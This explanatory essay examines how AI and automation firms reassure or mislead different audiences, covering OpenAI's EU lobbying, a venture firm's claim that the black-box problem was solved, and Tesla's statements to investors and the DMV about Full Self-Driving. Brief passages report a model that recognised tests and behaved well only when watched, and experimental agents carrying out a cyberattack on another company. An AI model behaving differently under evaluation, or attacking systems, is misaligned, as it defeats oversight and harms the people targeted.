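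Samuel denied that this made the machine superior to people, since it only did in seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. He expected later machines to discuss business problems with their owners, change their own rules and even design more powerful machines. But he argued that they could do none of this until people understood intelligence well enough to show them how, so human understanding would always stay ahead of the machines and people would keep control of them.

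Samuel had programmed the computer to learn without specifying which moves to make. A machine can follow its program exactly and still do things that its programmer did not foresee and could not match. His conclusion about control also assumed that nobody could build an intelligent machine without understanding how intelligence works. He acknowledged one possible exception, a machine as complex as the brain that might act independently of people, but he thought building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

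Burck described the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, an early device that imitated brain cells and strengthened its connections after successful responses. Today's language models also learn by adjusting connections, and they have become highly capable without their makers fully understanding how they work. Samuel's reassurance was reasonable for the programs of 1964, but the technology that later succeeded was closer to the exception he had made.

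Popular histories of AI, including Pamela McCorduck's *Machines Who Think* and Daniel Crevier's *AI*, add that IBM gave up AI research to protect its message. In the usual version, shareholders complained about money spent on games, sales staff found that thinking machines frightened customers, and an internal report in about 1960 advised the company to stop. IBM does not seem to have published that report, which would be the best evidence. Neither Yood's archival findings, as Penn State describes them, nor the chapter on *Desk Set* mentions such a decision. McCorduck relied heavily on interviews, so the motive may come from what people remembered years later. IBM may well have cut back its AI research, but the evidence that it did so to protect its message is much weaker than the evidence for the publicity campaign itself.

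Burck noted that many researchers, too, "shudder at the phrase" artificial intelligence, because its human overtones provoked emotional reactions they considered irrelevant. Others had no such reservations. Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and still stood by the prediction in 1964. Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected computers to be smarter than people in many ways within thirty years.

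By denying that computers could think, firms made worries about them easier to dismiss, including worries that did not depend on machines thinking. In the journal Science, David Johnson and Arthur Kobler had warned that people would let computers make decisions for them because the answers looked neat and certain. They also feared that military systems would react too fast for the people nominally in charge to exercise judgment. Both dangers are worse if the machine is unintelligent. The psychologist Ulric Neisser made a similar point in Fortune, writing that if machines really thought as people do, there would be no more reason to fear them than to fear people.

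Burck granted that Johnson and Kobler had a valid point, but called their case "one-sided" and complained that it came from "supposition and extrapolation" rather than experience. He expected any business that let a machine decide for it to lose out to competitors. Some computer specialists objected that Johnson and Kobler assumed computer owners were "vastly stupid". If a computer only does what people tell it, foolish people must be to blame for any harm, and businessmen who read Fortune probably didn't consider themselves foolish.

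### OpenAI in Washington and Brussels

OpenAI made this argument in more legal terms to European officials in 2022. This became controversial the following year because its chief executive, Sam Altman, was by then asking for regulation. On 16 May 2023 he told a US Senate hearing that companies should need a licence for the most powerful AI systems, and that the agency issuing licences should be able to revoke them and enforce safety standards. He then toured world capitals calling for global rules.

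*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) revealed documents that TIME had obtained from the European Commission under freedom of information rules. They showed that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, while it was still being negotiated. In June 2022, three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels and said they were worried that the law would treat general-purpose systems, which have no single use, as high-risk. An official with knowledge of the meeting told Perrigo that the employees did not explain what good regulation would look like.

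OpenAI answered that September in a seven-page white paper. The draft law put its strictest duties, including transparency, traceability and human oversight, on systems it classed as "high-risk". The company wrote that GPT-3, its language model at the time, was "not a high-risk system" by itself, but acknowledged that customers could use it in high-risk ways.

OpenAI illustrated the difference with recruitment. It would not support an employer using GPT-3 to decide who was eligible for a job, but it might allow the model to suggest wording for a job advertisement that a person would then review. The model is the same in both cases, but only the first use could unfairly deny an applicant a job, so OpenAI wanted the strictest duties to depend on the use. OpenAI said it could enforce such limits because customers reached GPT-3 through an online connection it controlled. This let it check who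 signed up and stop repeated abuse.

The paper's most persuasive argument was about a draft clause that exempted providers that ruled out high-risk uses in their instructions. The next clause withdrew the exemption from a provider with "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI objected that a company that never looked for misuse would never have such reasons, so the law would reward companies for ignorance. It proposed exempting providers that ruled out high-risk uses, checked periodically for misuse and took reasonable measures against it. This would have encouraged companies to look for misuse, but OpenAI's wording did not assign anyone outside the company to decide whether the measures were reasonable.

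OpenAI made three other requests:

- It opposed an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if its text could falsely appear to be a person's authentic work. GPT-3 could in theory produce such text, the company conceded, but it thought that rules on disclosing AI-generated content were enough.
- It wanted to make safety fixes without a new official assessment each time, for example when the language of hate speech changed. If a fix later seemed to have done harm, the company would have to reverse it and have it assessed.
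- It wanted the law to leave out low-risk work in sensitive fields, such as drafting exam questions for a teacher to edit. It agreed that a system making hiring decisions should count as high-risk.

The text moved closer to OpenAI's position. In April 2023, Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that Parliament's negotiators had deleted an entry that would have classified general-purpose systems as high-risk in themselves. The version Parliament approved on 14 June instead gave a smaller set of duties to providers of "foundation models", powerful systems trained on large amounts of data. Providers had to prevent their models from generating illegal content, disclose whether they had used copyrighted training material, and assess risks. This version no longer included the amendment about human-seeming text, and it added an exemption for systems that merely helped people make decisions.

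Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo, "They got what they asked for." Her remark describes the result but does not show that OpenAI caused it. Microsoft and Google had also argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that apply AI to risky uses. Legislators also had new events to consider. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) points out that the popularity of ChatGPT, released two months after the white paper, had surprised them.

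OpenAI arguably did not contradict itself. Altman asked for licences for the most powerful systems, while GPT-3 was already more than two years old when OpenAI wrote the paper. "High-risk" was also a legal category. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (2023) traces it to a Commission document of February 2020, which judged risk by sector and intended use, and OpenAI was largely applying that logic. A company can consistently believe that ordinary models need light rules and that much more powerful ones need a licence. OpenAI also told TIME that policymakers had asked for its views, and that it had since spoken publicly about the technology's advancing capabilities.

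But OpenAI's argument went beyond GPT-3. It feared that the draft would cover "all our general purpose AI systems", and it proposed no level of capability at which a general model should face strict duties, although Altman's licensing plan depended on such a threshold. OpenAI's description of its own controls also weakened its conclusion, because if it could detect and block misuse by its customers, it was well placed to bear some of the legal responsibility for doing so.

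Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now summed up the paper for Perrigo as "trust us to self-regulate". He complained that OpenAI boasted about its precautions but refused to let lawmakers make them the legal minimum. This criticism was a little unfair, because OpenAI had offered to make misuse checks a condition of the exemption. Still, anyone who heard only Altman's speeches would have overestimated how much binding regulation the company would accept. In May 2023, the month of the Senate hearing, he said OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, then withdrew the threat.

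### The claim that the black box was open

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, told governments in 2023 that the "black box" problem, one of the main worries about AI, had already been dealt with. People often call AI models black boxes because nobody can fully explain why they give the answers they do. Engineers write the program that trains a model, but training automatically sets the billions of numbers that determine the model's behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to make sense of these numbers. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's team in this field, described it to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours as using a model's internals to understand it.

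In *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, a statement to a US Senate forum on 6 December 2023, Casado (2023), a partner at the firm, acknowledged that advocates of safety rules often point to the black box problem, but wrote that "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem". He did not name the advances. Earlier in the statement, he criticised people who predict catastrophe for offering "minimal or no data to substantiate their claims".

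The firm had already sent nearly the same sentence to President Biden, and also sent it to the UK Parliament. If Anyone Builds It's *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* quotes the wording as "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". The page is from the website of a book that warns about AI, so it is not a neutral source, but its quotation closely matches Casado's statement. The firm reused other passages too. Andreessen Horowitz's *written evidence on Large Language Models*, submitted to a House of Lords committee, says that "America's AI leadership is crucial", as Casado told the senators.

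Casado was defending open-source AI models, which anyone can download and modify. His main safety argument was that thousands of people can inspect open software and find its flaws. Inspection works much less well for a neural network than for ordinary code, because a programmer can read what each line of code does but can inspect every number in a network without learning how it will behave. Outsiders can still test an open model and study its insides, which gives it real advantages over a closed one, but neither is the same as reading code. Casado's argument that open inspection made "overbearing regulations unnecessary" therefore depended on the black-box problem being solved.

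Researchers rejected the claim. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, Nanda said that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known it was false, and that it was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, said in 2024 that it was quite accurate to say "we don't understand how neural networks work". In January 2025, a large group from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several universities and other organisations published a survey of the field titled *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the problem was solved. In June, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported that the heads of the largest AI companies all agreed that their models were black boxes.

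A 2024 demonstration by the research group Transluce shows the state of progress a year after Casado's statement. At the time, many language models wrongly answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Transluce had recorded which kinds of text most strongly activated each part of a small open model, Llama 3.1-8B, and had trained another AI to summarise the patterns in English. When the small model was asked to compare the two numbers, some of its most active parts were associated with dates, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Bible verses. As a date or a verse, 9.11 comes after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those parts, the model gave the right answer.

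Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of the book, applauded at the demonstration and wrote that he had never before seen anyone fix a language model's mistake by finding its cause inside the model. He added that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line conventional program. Transluce had explained one error in a small model, whereas Andreessen Horowitz had told governments that the general problem was solved.

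Some critics think that talk of black boxes also misleads. Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth* uses the term for the difficulty of explaining the statistics by which a model links words, and accuses the AI industry of building myths around it. This criticism helps counter suggestions that a model must contain a mysterious mind. But a regulator who wants to know why a model rejected a loan application still cannot get a reliable answer from the model's internals.

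There are also good reasons to be optimistic about the research. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, which should make them easier to understand than many things scientists study. Casado could have cited such arguments to say that researchers might one day solve the problem, but he said they had already solved it, which was overclaiming as well as reassurance.

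Casado later admitted, when pressed, that the claim was wrong. So did the programmer John Carmack, who had signed the statement to Biden along with Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun and others. Carmack said that he "hadn't proofread" it and that the claim was "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". *If Anyone Builds It* reports no known attempt by the firm or any signatory to correct the record with either government. The claim does not seem to have convinced the Senate, which still noted in its later roadmap for AI policy that black boxes might make it hard to tell whether companies were obeying the law (quoted in Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*).

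### When such reassurances are true

"It is only a tool" is a fair description of a system if its users can predict its behaviour and check its results before acting on them. A payroll computer of the 1950s mostly met this test, since a clerk could recalculate any wage. The description is less accurate for a system that takes many steps by itself, too fast for anyone to follow. The experimental agents that carried out OpenAI's cyberattack in July 2026 were tools in the sense that people had built and started them, but that did not help anyone stop them in time. A tool can also be dangerous when people trust it too much, as Johnson and Kobler's worry illustrates.

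Placing the risk with users is reasonable when the harm depends on a choice they make knowingly and the maker cannot easily prevent. An employer who lets a text generator reject job applicants, against its maker's instructions, deserves much of the blame. But if the model itself favours some applicants over others for bad reasons, the fault affects every employer who uses it, and most of them cannot detect it. The maker can test for it once for all of them. Placing the risk with users also works poorly for a model that can help anyone carry out a serious cyberattack, because the most dangerous users are the least likely to obey the law.

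A claim that a problem is solved needs the most evidence, because it invites people to stop working on it. The speaker should be able to name the solution and show that it covers the whole problem, and other people should be able to repeat the result. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, meets a high standard of this kind. Its engineers could have said exactly what each number inside it meant, as *If Anyone Builds It* points out, but no such account exists for a large language model.

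Even a perfect test result can be misleading. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for harmful behaviour. The model had learned to recognise when it was being tested, and it behaved badly in 0% of the tests, as if Anthropic had "magically solved alignment", the problem of making AI do what people intend.

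## How a firm tells two audiences different things

In December 2020 a Tesla lawyer told California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that nothing in the company's "Full Self-Driving" package made its cars autonomous. In January 2021 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors he was highly confident that the cars would drive themselves more reliably than people by the end of the year. Other firms may have given different audiences accounts that differed as much, but outsiders seldom see what firms say in private.

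### The levels of driving automation

Both accounts refer to a scale from SAE International, an engineering body that sets vehicle standards. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, and an SAE International chart (2021) explains what the person in the driver's seat has to do at each.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
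|---|---|---|
| 0: no automation | Gives warnings and momentary help | Drives |
| 1: driver assistance | Steers, or controls speed | Drives and supervises constantly |
| 2: partial automation | Steers and controls speed | Supervises constantly and steps in as needed |
| 3: conditional automation | Drives in limited conditions | Drives when the system asks |
| 4: high automation | Drives in limited conditions | Never has to take over while it is on |
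| 5: full automation | Drives in all conditions | Never has to take over |

The most important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3, where the job of watching the road passes from the person to the car. A system's level depends on the role its design gives the person, not on how well it performs. A car could complete a hundred trips without help and still be Level 2, as long as its maker keeps requiring a person to supervise it. California requires a permit before a company runs cars of Level 3 or higher on public roads, so an accurate "Level 2" label can also spare a company from needing that permit.

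### What Tesla told investors and the DMV

By early 2021 Tesla was charging $10,000 for Full Self-Driving, according to Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021). It was also testing the package's newest feature, City Streets, which steers through junctions and along ordinary roads. Tesla told the DMV in a November 2020 letter that the test software could not recognise or respond to road debris, emergency vehicles, construction zones or bad weather, among other things.

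Eric Williams, Tesla's associate general counsel, wrote again in December to Miguel Acosta, who ran the DMV's autonomous vehicles branch. "Currently neither Autopilot nor FSD Capability is an autonomous system," he wrote, according to Carscoops. Autopilot was Tesla's more basic driver-assistance system. Electrek's *Tesla’s communications with DMV over Full Self-Driving are released* reports that Williams did not expect any change that would "shift the responsibility" for driving to the system, so the final release of City Streets would still be Level 2. He added that if Tesla later developed truly autonomous features, it would first get any permits they needed. In an interview the same month, Musk said he was "extremely confident" that Teslas would reach Level 5 by the end of 2021, Ars Technica reported.

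Musk made a similar forecast on Tesla's earnings call of 27 January 2021. In the transcript from Rev (2021), he says that the software completed most of his drives without his intervention, even to places the car had never been. After predicting better-than-human reliability that year, he turned straight to Tesla's share price, asking "how does one justify the value of the company being where it is?" According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla engineer told California DMV that Elon Musk overstated self-driving capability*, Tesla had earlier raised more than $2 billion in 2019, after Musk made several predictions about driverless taxis that did not come true.

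On 9 March 2021, four DMV officials questioned Tesla staff on a conference call. They asked CJ Moore, a director of Autopilot software, to address Musk's messages about Level 5 from an engineering perspective. In a memo of the call, which the California DMV (2021) released two months later, Acosta wrote that Musk's tweet "does not match engineering reality per CJ" and that "Tesla is at Level 2 currently". Tesla's staff said that Musk was extrapolating from the rate of improvement, but they could not say whether that rate would bring the cars to Level 5 by the end of the year.

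They also told the DMV that to move to a higher level, the cars would have to travel one or two million miles per driver intervention. The City Streets test, with 824 cars, had covered about 153,000 miles. Even with no interventions, a test of that length could have shown (at the usual 95% confidence) only that they happened less than about once every 51,000 miles. Drivers clearly did step in, since Musk had said only that drives without interventions were "more common than not". If his drives averaged 20 miles and slightly more than half needed no help, he was intervening about once every 30 miles. On that assumption, his forecast required the software to become more than 30,000 times as reliable within 11 months.

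Acosta's notes are not a transcript, and the DMV blacked out part of the memo, so Moore's exact words are unknown. Neither Moore nor Tesla immediately commented when Reuters reported on the memo. But the notes are consistent with what Williams had written in December. In April, Acosta wrote to Williams that Tesla still called City Streets a Level 2 feature, "notwithstanding other public messaging" about full automation. He warned that public misunderstanding of the technology's limits "can have tragic consequences".

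Fred Lambert, Electrek's editor, read Williams's letters and found no contradiction. He argued that City Streets would stay at Level 2, but that a later update could make the cars fully autonomous once regulators approved. He saw "a company actively trying to avoid being regulated", with confusing product names. His argument makes Musk's forecast consistent with the letters, but it is harder to reconcile with the March call, when the DMV asked one of Tesla's software directors about the forecast and the director did not defend it. Musk may have believed what he told investors, but his company's evidence did not support it.

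### The advertising case

In July 2022 the California DMV accused Tesla of false advertising and asked for the power to suspend or revoke Tesla's licence to sell cars. The DMV's *Accusation* (2022) quotes Tesla's website on five dates from May 2021 onwards. The site described a system designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Owners would only have to get in and name a destination, and if they said nothing the car would check their calendar. On arrival they could get out and the car would park itself. A disclaimer on the site said that the current features required active supervision and did not make the car autonomous. The DMV argued that the disclaimer contradicted the claims and therefore "does not cure the violation".

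According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023), Tesla first argued that the DMV had acted too late, because the agency had known all along that the company had used the name Autopilot since 2014 and Full Self-Driving Capability since 2016. Tesla also claimed a constitutional right to free speech. The delay may have been unfair to Tesla, but it had no bearing on whether buyers understood the names. At a hearing in June 2024, Tesla's lawyers said its many disclosures kept the advertising from being misleading. They added that "capabilities" meant the cars would be able to drive themselves after future software updates, not that they already could, as Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024) reported. The judge let the case go ahead.

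After five days of hearings in July 2025, an administrative law judge found both names misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. She described the Autopilot name as part of a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (Electrek, 2026). Tesla had argued that no customer was harmed. According to the entertainment site Attack of the Fanboy, the judge replied that the DMV could act to prevent deceptive advertising without showing that the advertising had deceived or injured any particular person.

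According to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the DMV adopted her findings in December 2025 but reduced the penalties. It put the manufacturing suspension permanently on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" or have its dealer licence suspended for 30 days. Tesla had already renamed the other package "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In February 2026, the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep both licences.

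In a complaint dated 13 February, Tesla asked a Los Angeles court to throw out the DMV's order, which it said "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). Tesla argues, among other things, that the DMV never proved that the names misled consumers, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*. Even if Tesla wins on that point, its letters to the DMV would still conflict with its advertising.

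### Tesla's driverless cars

Tesla did eventually put driverless cars on the road. In August 2026 its taxis in Austin, Texas, appeared to be running without supervision (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). By early November the service had no safety monitor in the car in seven cities in Texas and Florida, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启*, 2026). Another Chinese outlet, 界面新闻, counted eight cities by including one in California (*特斯拉无人驾驶网约车服务已在美国8个城市运营*, 2026), which suggests that the Californian cars still carry a monitor.

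A service that works without a driver only in certain cities is Level 4, so Tesla still has not reached the Level 5 that Musk forecast for the end of 2021. People who took Williams's letters as proof that Tesla would never get beyond Level 2 were also wrong. TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* puts the fleet's unsupervised driving at one million miles, about 200 million behind Waymo, its main American competitor. One million miles is also the shortest distance per intervention that Tesla's staff mentioned to the DMV in 2021, so Tesla has only just accumulated enough unsupervised miles to begin testing the fleet against that standard.

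### Speakers, channels, tenses and small print

Tesla kept its two accounts apart partly by using different speakers. Musk addressed investors and the public, while lawyers and engineers dealt with the DMV. On the March call, officials asked about a tweet Musk had posted that day, promising a download button for the test software. Tesla's staff, who answered to the regulator but did not control what the public heard, said they could not comment on the button's details and that any further expansion of the test would have to be "aligned with Elon Musk". OpenAI also used different speakers. Its staff lobbied against parts of the European Union's AI law in a white paper, and Sam Altman later called for regulation on stage.

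The channels also differed. An earnings call reaches investors and journalists at once, while a letter to an agency normally reaches only a few officials. A firm can therefore tell each audience what suits it, as economic models of a speaker with two audiences predict. Spreading claims across many channels can also protect a firm in court. In October 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that Tesla buyers could not sue as a group over claims that its cars could fully drive themselves, because there was no proof that they had all seen the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. The court did not decide whether the statement was true.

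Musk described what the cars would do soon, while Williams described what they did at the time, so their statements did not contradict each other. Autoblog defended Tesla on this ground, noting that the company had never claimed the package made a car autonomous. But customers paid the $10,000 upfront for an ability that had no delivery date. A forecast used to support a price should come with a date and the evidence for it, and Tesla's staff could not vouch for the date Musk had given.

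Tesla could give both accounts on the same page by putting one in small print. Its website had long warned that drivers must supervise the car, but Engadget wrote in *Tesla told the California DMV Elon Musk exaggerated Full Self-Driving timeline* that such disclaimers "mean little when Musk contradicts them". They mainly help the firm, which can point to them after a crash or a complaint. A disclaimer protects buyers better when they cannot miss it. Tesla did more for buyers by adding "(Supervised)" to the product's name than it had with the old warning, because everyone who hears the name also hears the disclaimer.

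### Words with two meanings

A speaker can use the same words to give two audiences different messages, even when addressing both at once. A word is polysemous if it has two or more related meanings. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* distinguishes innocent polysemy, which relies on the normal flexibility of language, from strategic polysemy, in which a speaker conveys different meanings to different audiences or a meaning he can later deny. The paper compares the strategic kind with political insinuation. When George W. Bush cited the Dred Scott case, a notorious 1857 ruling on slavery, as an example of a wrong Supreme Court decision, he hinted, without committing himself, that he would be willing to overturn the abortion ruling *Roe v. Wade*.

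The paper coins the word "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight", for a version of this that it finds throughout AI. A speaker uses a technical term to evoke its familiar meaning, then retreats to its narrow definition when someone objects. For example, most people take "learns" to mean "comes to understand", while engineers say a program learns if it adjusts its internal numbers to make fewer errors on examples. A salesperson can say "it learns from your business" and let the customer assume the familiar meaning.

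"Reasoning" has a similar history. "Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" popularised a technique in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Despite its title, the paper leaves open whether the model is "actually 'reasoning'", but developers went on to advertise their models' reasoning abilities. "Intelligence" is even looser, since one survey found more than 70 definitions. An "agent", in the technical sense, can be any program that turns inputs into outputs, but Google tells customers that its agents have some autonomy to "make decisions, learn, and adapt".

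The word "alignment" can reassure people because it suggests that a system shares human values. Developers often measure it by something much narrower, such as whether a model's answers match raters' preferences. A company can truthfully report that it has aligned its model in this sense, and a legislator may take this to mean that the model is safe.

One objection is that technical fields need such words. Physicists give "work" and "force" special meanings, and statisticians do the same with "significant", which often misleads newspaper readers. Invented terms would be harder for everyone to understand. The paper partly agrees. It accepts that "agent" has a long and legitimate history in computer science, and it quotes a scholar, Rehak, who thinks such terms do no harm while only specialists use them. It objects when the words reach investors, journalists and lawmakers, who do not know the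 technical definitions, and when the speaker benefits from their misunderstanding.

The paper's definition of "strategic" is very broad, however. It requires only that the misunderstanding was foreseeable and that institutions reward it, not that anyone intended to mislead. This avoids guessing at motives, but it also covers a careful researcher whose ordinary technical term ends up in a headline. Most of the paper's examples show only that a speaker could retreat to a narrower meaning, but Tesla's lawyers actually did. The company sold Full Self-Driving "Capability", a name most buyers would take to mean something the car could do, and told a judge that the word "capability" referred to the future.

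The technical meaning is not always more accurate than the ordinary one. The paper describes an agentic system as a loop that generates text, calls other software and repeats until it reaches a stopping point. That description is correct, but a regulator who heard only this would underestimate a system that can plan and carry out a cyberattack. As AI systems do more of what the ordinary words describe, firms may find the narrow technical definitions more useful for playing down danger.

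### Babylon Health and Amazon Rekognition

Babylon Health, a London company, offered an app that asked patients about their symptoms and suggested possible causes. In June 2018 it announced that its AI had scored 81% on questions like those in the qualifying exam for British general practitioners, where the average pass mark over the previous five years had been 72%. It presented this as matching the accuracy of human doctors. But Babylon had registered its symptom checker with Britain's medical regulator, the MHRA, as a Class I device, the lowest-risk category. Makers of most Class I products certified for themselves that they met the rules, without an outside check.

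The classification may well have been lawful, because the rules dated from 1993 and barely covered apps. Like an SAE level, a device's class depended largely on what its maker designed it to do, so Babylon could describe a modest purpose to the regulator while claiming remarkable performance in public. In The Lancet that November, Hamish Fraser, Enrico Coiera and David Wong concluded that Babylon's own study had not shown that its system could outperform doctors in any realistic situation, and that the system might do significantly worse. In December 2020 the MHRA told David Watkins, a hospital doctor who had repeatedly reported flaws in the app, that it shared his concerns.

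Amazon's case concerned a setting in Rekognition, its software that compares faces in photographs and gives each possible match a confidence score. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) obtained public records showing that Amazon had promoted Rekognition to police in Orlando, Florida, and to a sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon. That July the ACLU used the software's default setting, which reported any match that scored 80% or more, to compare photographs of every member of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members.

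Amazon replied that an 80% confidence threshold was fine for recognising hot dogs or chairs, but that it advised police to use at least 95%. A day later one of its executives, Matt Wood, said police should use 99%, and reported that Amazon had found no false matches at that setting in a similar test with many more faces. Raising the threshold does reduce false matches, though it also misses more true ones, so this was a reasonable criticism of the ACLU's test. It was a much weaker defence of how Amazon sold the product, because the default threshold was the same for police as for every other customer. In January 2019 the Washington County sheriff's office told Gizmodo that it did not set or use a confidence threshold. Its deputies reviewed the closest candidates themselves, which was a different safeguard from the one Amazon had described. Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition in June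 2020, at first for a year and later indefinitely.

### How contradictions come to light

Public records laws exposed both Amazon's dealings with the police and Tesla's with the DMV. Aaron Greenspan of PlainSite, a website that publishes legal documents, asked the DMV on 12 April 2021 for its notes of any calls between Williams and Acosta the month before. He received the memo in less than four weeks. The DMV withheld internal emails and part of the memo, arguing that publication would discourage frank discussion among its staff. Acosta, who had written the memo, was the official responsible for deciding what to withhold. The DMV had also withheld some documents when the reporter Aarian Marshall made an earlier request, according to the correspondence in MuckRock's *California DMV + Tesla Full Self-Driving* (2020). Records laws cover only what reaches a public body, so they would not have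 uncovered an engineer's doubts that stayed inside Tesla.

Courts can go further because each side in a case can demand documents from the other, a process called discovery. The DMV sent Tesla such a demand along with its accusation. But many cases end before the public sees the evidence. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) reports that Tesla quietly settled a suit over a fatal 2023 crash that had led to a defect investigation. A settlement can compensate a family without giving other drivers any new information.

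Regulators themselves can also compare a firm's statements. The DMV's officials had read Musk's tweets before the March call and asked Tesla's staff to explain them. Jennifer Berry, one of the officials on the call, was among the lawyers who brought the advertising case the following year. But the DMV's decision came more than four and a half years after the call, and Tesla used the department's long silence about the product names as a defence. Axios reported that in March 2021 the DMV would not comment on whether it considered the name "Full Self-Driving" misleading. Acosta warned Tesla that April only by email, and the public learned of the warning because Greenspan had asked for the file.

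## Whether warnings of danger are a sales pitch

The leading AI developers have warned for years that their technology could do great harm, even cause human extinction, while raising ever larger sums from investors. Many critics have concluded that the warnings help raise the money.

### The argument and its premises

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". His main complaint was about people outside the companies, such as academics and journalists, who he said accepted companies' claims about how much their products would change the world and simply replaced the promised benefits with harms. Such criticism publicizes a company's products without the company having to plan it.

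In 2026 several writers applied the idea to the warnings of AI executives and their staff. Their argument has four steps:

1. A system that could destroy humanity must be extremely powerful.
2. Customers and investors pay for power.
3. AI firms know this.
4. Their warnings are therefore advertising.

The communication professor Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, since investors would otherwise wonder what they were paying for. He jokes that if AI can wipe out civilisation, "it can surely handle some work emails". He writes that warnings of danger are part of the sales effort, "intentional or not", and that the risks may also be real.

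In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, the Canadian technology critic Marx (2026) compares the idea of AI turning on its makers to the plot of a science fiction film, and argues that such stories win press coverage and impress investors. Marx thinks the greater threat is environmental and comes from the companies themselves.

Danger only sometimes implies power. A machine that could kill everyone would have to be very capable, but IBM's Watson gave unsafe cancer advice because it was not capable enough. A system can also be powerful in a way that is useless to a buyer.

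The premise about what people pay for is weaker, because customers want power they can control. Harrow, the invented firm that sells the claims program Adjuster, would lose insurers' business if it warned them that Adjuster might pay claims to itself. Some investors, however, will accept a small chance of catastrophe for a large chance of enormous profit, particularly if they expect the catastrophe to happen whether or not they invest. The argument is therefore stronger for firms selling shares than for firms selling software.

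The third step requires evidence of what executives were thinking, which critics seldom have. Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion is about why firms issue warnings, and the warnings could still be accurate. Companies that sell smoke alarms, for example, profit from the fear of fire, which is a real danger.

Richard Seymour tries to fill this gap in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He accepts that the AI researchers who warn of extinction mean what they say, but argues that they are mistaken. He writes that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. He says researchers call a regular pattern in the model's behaviour a "goal" because the word helps them predict what it will do, and then treat this goal as a real cause that could lead the model to protect itself or gather resources. This argument does address whether the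 danger exists, but a system can do damage without having goals of its own. In July 2026 OpenAI's experimental agents attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the attack was real whether or not the agents had goals of their own.

### Selling, distracting and shutting out rivals

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) separates three motives that critics attribute to AI firms. The motives involve different audiences, so different evidence would support each.

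| Alleged motive | What the firm would gain | What it would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| Selling | Customers and investors who are impressed by the technology's power | Stress the danger most to the people who pay |
| Distracting | Less attention to harms that AI is already causing | Talk about future catastrophes and say little about present harms |
| Shutting out rivals | Rules that the firm can meet and competitors cannot | Support rules modelled on its own practices and oppose stricter ones |

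Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption distracts the public from data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich. Matthew Petti is more concerned about rules. He argues in Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) that fear of superintelligence is leading to decisions that concentrate the industry and make it less open. His claim could be true even if nobody in the safety movement wants that result.

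Other critics suspect several motives at once. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) suspects that the warnings are meant to hide everyday harms such as copyright theft, prepare for a share sale, and bring in rules that hinder rivals. Jones also calls the existential threat "very real" and complains that exaggeration obscures it.

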